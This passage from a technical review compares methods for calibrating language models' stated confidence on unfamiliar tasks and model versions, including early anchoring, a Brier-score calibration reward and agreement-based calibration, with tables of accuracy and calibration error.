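| Evidential | 92.7 / 2.5 | 79.8 / 11.1 | 92.4 / 3.2 | 72.2 / 16.1 |
| Early anchoring | 92.7 / 1.7 | 77.6 / 9.3 | 92.2 / 2.5 | 73.1 / 12.5 |

Early anchoring cut ECE by roughly half or more on all three new sets, but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2.2 points. The evidential method trains the model to output an amount of evidence for each answer and suppresses excessive evidence. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge was slightly higher than early anchoring's, but it lost no accuracy, so it may be the better choice there.

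With ordinary fine-tuning, average confidence (again calculated by adding accuracy and ECE) was 97% to 99% on all four sets, while accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. Confidence barely fell, as with the CIFAR-10 network on corrupted images. With early anchoring, confidence fell by about 8 points from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge, roughly half as much as accuracy did.

The change of task explains little of the ordinary model's error. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE on that dataset was 17.2%, only a percentage point lower than after training on ARC-Easy. With early anchoring, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.6% after training on the same dataset and 9.3% after training on ARC-Easy. Early anchoring removed most of the overconfidence that came from fine-tuning, and much of what remained came from the change of task.

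The comparison doesn't include the ordinary model with a temperature fitted on held-out ARC-Easy questions. That temperature would also lower the model's confidence, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires the new training method.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Many models now learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which they try to solve problems and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$ as well, and subtract a Brier score:

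$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average at a stated confidence of 60%, and 0.20 at 100%.

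Replacing the Brier score with the NLL would break this property. An answer with a calibrated confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the reward of 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and has a stated confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on HotpotQA, a data set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make the answers to many questions uncertain. They tested the model on six unseen data sets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics. In a second experiment, they trained on mathematics and tested on five other data sets. All figures are percentages.

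| Training task | Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original model | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| | Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| | Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| | Calibration reward | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
| Mathematics | Original model | 56.1 | 39 | 47.8 | 45 |
| | Ordinary reward | 72.9 | 26 | 52.5 | 49 |
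| | Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 72.9 | 10 | 52.5 | 33 |
| | Calibration reward | 72.7 | 10 | 50.9 | 25 |
| | Calibration reward after a warm-up | 72.2 | 8 | 43.8 | 18 |

The calibration reward roughly halved ECE on unseen tasks compared with the ordinary reward, with little or no loss of accuracy. The method is source-only because it uses labelled answers from the training task and nothing from the new ones. But ECE on the unseen tasks was still 21%, seven times the figure on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues say the error on new tasks is often high.

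The separate classifier is a second language model trained on labelled answers to predict whether the first model is right. After training on HotpotQA, its ECE is 3 to 4 points higher than the calibration reward's on both familiar and unseen tasks. After training on mathematics, its ECE matches the reward's on familiar tasks but is 8 points higher on unseen ones. A version of the classifier trained with a squared-error loss has an ECE on unseen tasks of 33% after HotpotQA and 27% after mathematics, which is better than the other version in one experiment and worse in the other. On familiar tasks, the two versions differ by at most 2 points.

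The warm-up in the last row first trained the model on 500 examples to which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had added written discussions of uncertainty. This gave the lowest ECE on unseen tasks, but accuracy fell below the original model's. The Brier score improved from 0.28 to 0.24 despite the lower accuracy. This is possible because the score here only compares stated confidence with correctness, so a model that is often wrong can still score well if its confidence is low enough.

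Damani and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from having the model discuss its uncertainty in writing before it states a confidence number. Without this discussion, the HotpotQA model's ECE on unseen tasks rose from 21% to 26%. Adding the discussion to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered ECE from 46% to 39%, so most of the gain comes from the change in reward.

### Using agreement instead of labels

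Zollo and colleagues calibrate a model without using correct answers. They sample two answers to each calibration question and record whether the answers match. A single comparison gives little information about a question, but the average over many questions is informative. For example, if the second answer matches the first on 70 of 100 questions whose answers have token probabilities near 95%, the method lowers the confidence for such answers to 70%. After calibration, the method needs only one sampled answer for each new question.

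One of the two variants tested uses isotonic regression to adjust token probabilities in this way. The other first trains a simple classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal features, then adjusts the classifier's output.

The method calibrates confidence to agreement, which may differ from correctness. Let $C$ be the confidence, $S$ the probability that another sampled answer agrees, and $Z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

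$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C]-C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C]-C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S \mid C]\bigr|$$

Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term on the right shrinks, on average, as the number of calibration questions grows. Nothing limits the second term, which is large when a model repeats the same mistake. The proof assumes that the calibration questions come from the same distribution as the new questions.

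This assumption holds in their standard experiments because the method uses unlabelled questions from the test distribution, so those results are not source-only. The shift tests are source-only because the method uses only unlabelled questions from another language or data set. The table gives ECE in percent for the shift tests.

| Method | New language | New mathematics set | New factual set |
|---|---|---|---|
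| Token probability | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Stated number | 17.5 | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| Adjusted token probability | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Learned agreement score | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

The language tests split mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance languages, and applied calibration learned on one group to the other. Both variants carried over well, probably because the kind of problem stayed the same.

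Adjusting the token probabilities did more harm than good when the adjustment was carried over between the two mathematics sets, GSM8K and PolyMath. On in-distribution questions, the same adjustment had reduced ECE from 10.2% to 4.5%, about the same as the learned score's 4.6%. On factual questions, the adjusted token probabilities were better calibrated than the learned score in-distribution (9.4% against 11.9%) but worse on a new set. As with the medical image classifiers that Sharifdeen and colleagues tested, in-distribution results were a poor guide to which method to choose.

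Differences in difficulty may explain some of the harm. One of the nine models answered 87% of the GSM8K questions correctly but only 46% of those in PolyMath. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement changes between data sets, and a large change in difficulty could well cause that.

Agreement among 100 samples had the lowest ECE in all three tests. It involves no fitting, so it can't be fitted to the wrong task, but it requires generating 100 more answers to every question. It also did much worse on factual questions than on mathematics, presumably because models more often repeat the same wrong fact.

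### Which methods are source-only?

The methods differ in what they need before anyone uses the model on a new task:

| Method | Data for fitting or training | Data from the new task | Source-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from other tasks | Labelled questions | None | Yes |
| Thermometer | Labelled questions | Unlabelled prompts | No |
| Thermometer, one temperature per question | Labelled questions | None | Yes |
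| Early anchoring | Labelled questions | None | Yes |
| Calibration reward | Labelled questions | None | Yes |
| Two-answer agreement, standard tests | None | Unlabelled prompts | No |
| Two-answer agreement, shift tests | Unlabelled questions | None | Yes |
| Agreement among 100 samples | None | None | Yes |

Here, "without target-domain data" means that the calibration step uses none. The vast amounts of text that language models are trained on before calibration may still include material close to the test questions, so a new task is not always as unfamiliar to a language model as images from a new scanner are to an image classifier.

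### How different can the new task be?

Several papers from 2026 found that calibration carries over less well as tasks become less alike. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a calibrator on labelled answers from one set of factual questions and applies it to another. The calibrator lowered ECE by 13.9 points on average relative to the uncorrected scores. Transfer from TriviaQA to SciQ worked well, but transfer to or from PopQA, whose questions are about more obscure people and things, was weaker.

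PopQA can still be useful for training. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a training method that, after training on PopQA, had an average calibration error of 6.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 8.5% for models with ordinary preference training. Accuracy was at least as high. (The error measure is a version of ECE for free-form answers.)

Results were mixed when the tasks differed more, such as mathematics and factual recall. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts confidence from a model's internal features. The predictions carried over between data sets that call for similar reasoning, but the gains were "highly inconsistent" between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Similarly, an earlier linear predictor on internal features by Damani and colleagues had an ECE of 10% on HotpotQA and 38% on unseen tasks.

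Calibration may carry over further when the model itself is trained to state its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. It reports better calibration on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a more extreme shift that needs separate interpretation.

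#### When the model changes too

Developers also update their models, and a calibrator fitted to one version may not suit the next. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a calibrator trained at one stage of a model's reinforcement learning had an ECE of 9.2% to 11.9% when applied at other stages. Results were less consistent on later versions of a model trained separately with Damani and colleagues' reward. Temperatures that Thermometer predicted from the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the larger, 70-billion-weight version.

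The most recent test is in *Pinocchio* (2026), which applies a single calibrator to thirteen models absent from its training data, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the calibrator was trained. *Pinocchio* reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC averaged 0.814 on the thirteen new models, compared with 0.862 on models in the training data. It was nearly the same on benchmarks left out of training (0.875) as on those included (0.877).

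The calibrator's scores therefore still separate right answers from wrong ones on new models and tasks. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every confidence were halved. A user of GPT-6 Astra can't tell from these figures whether answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.
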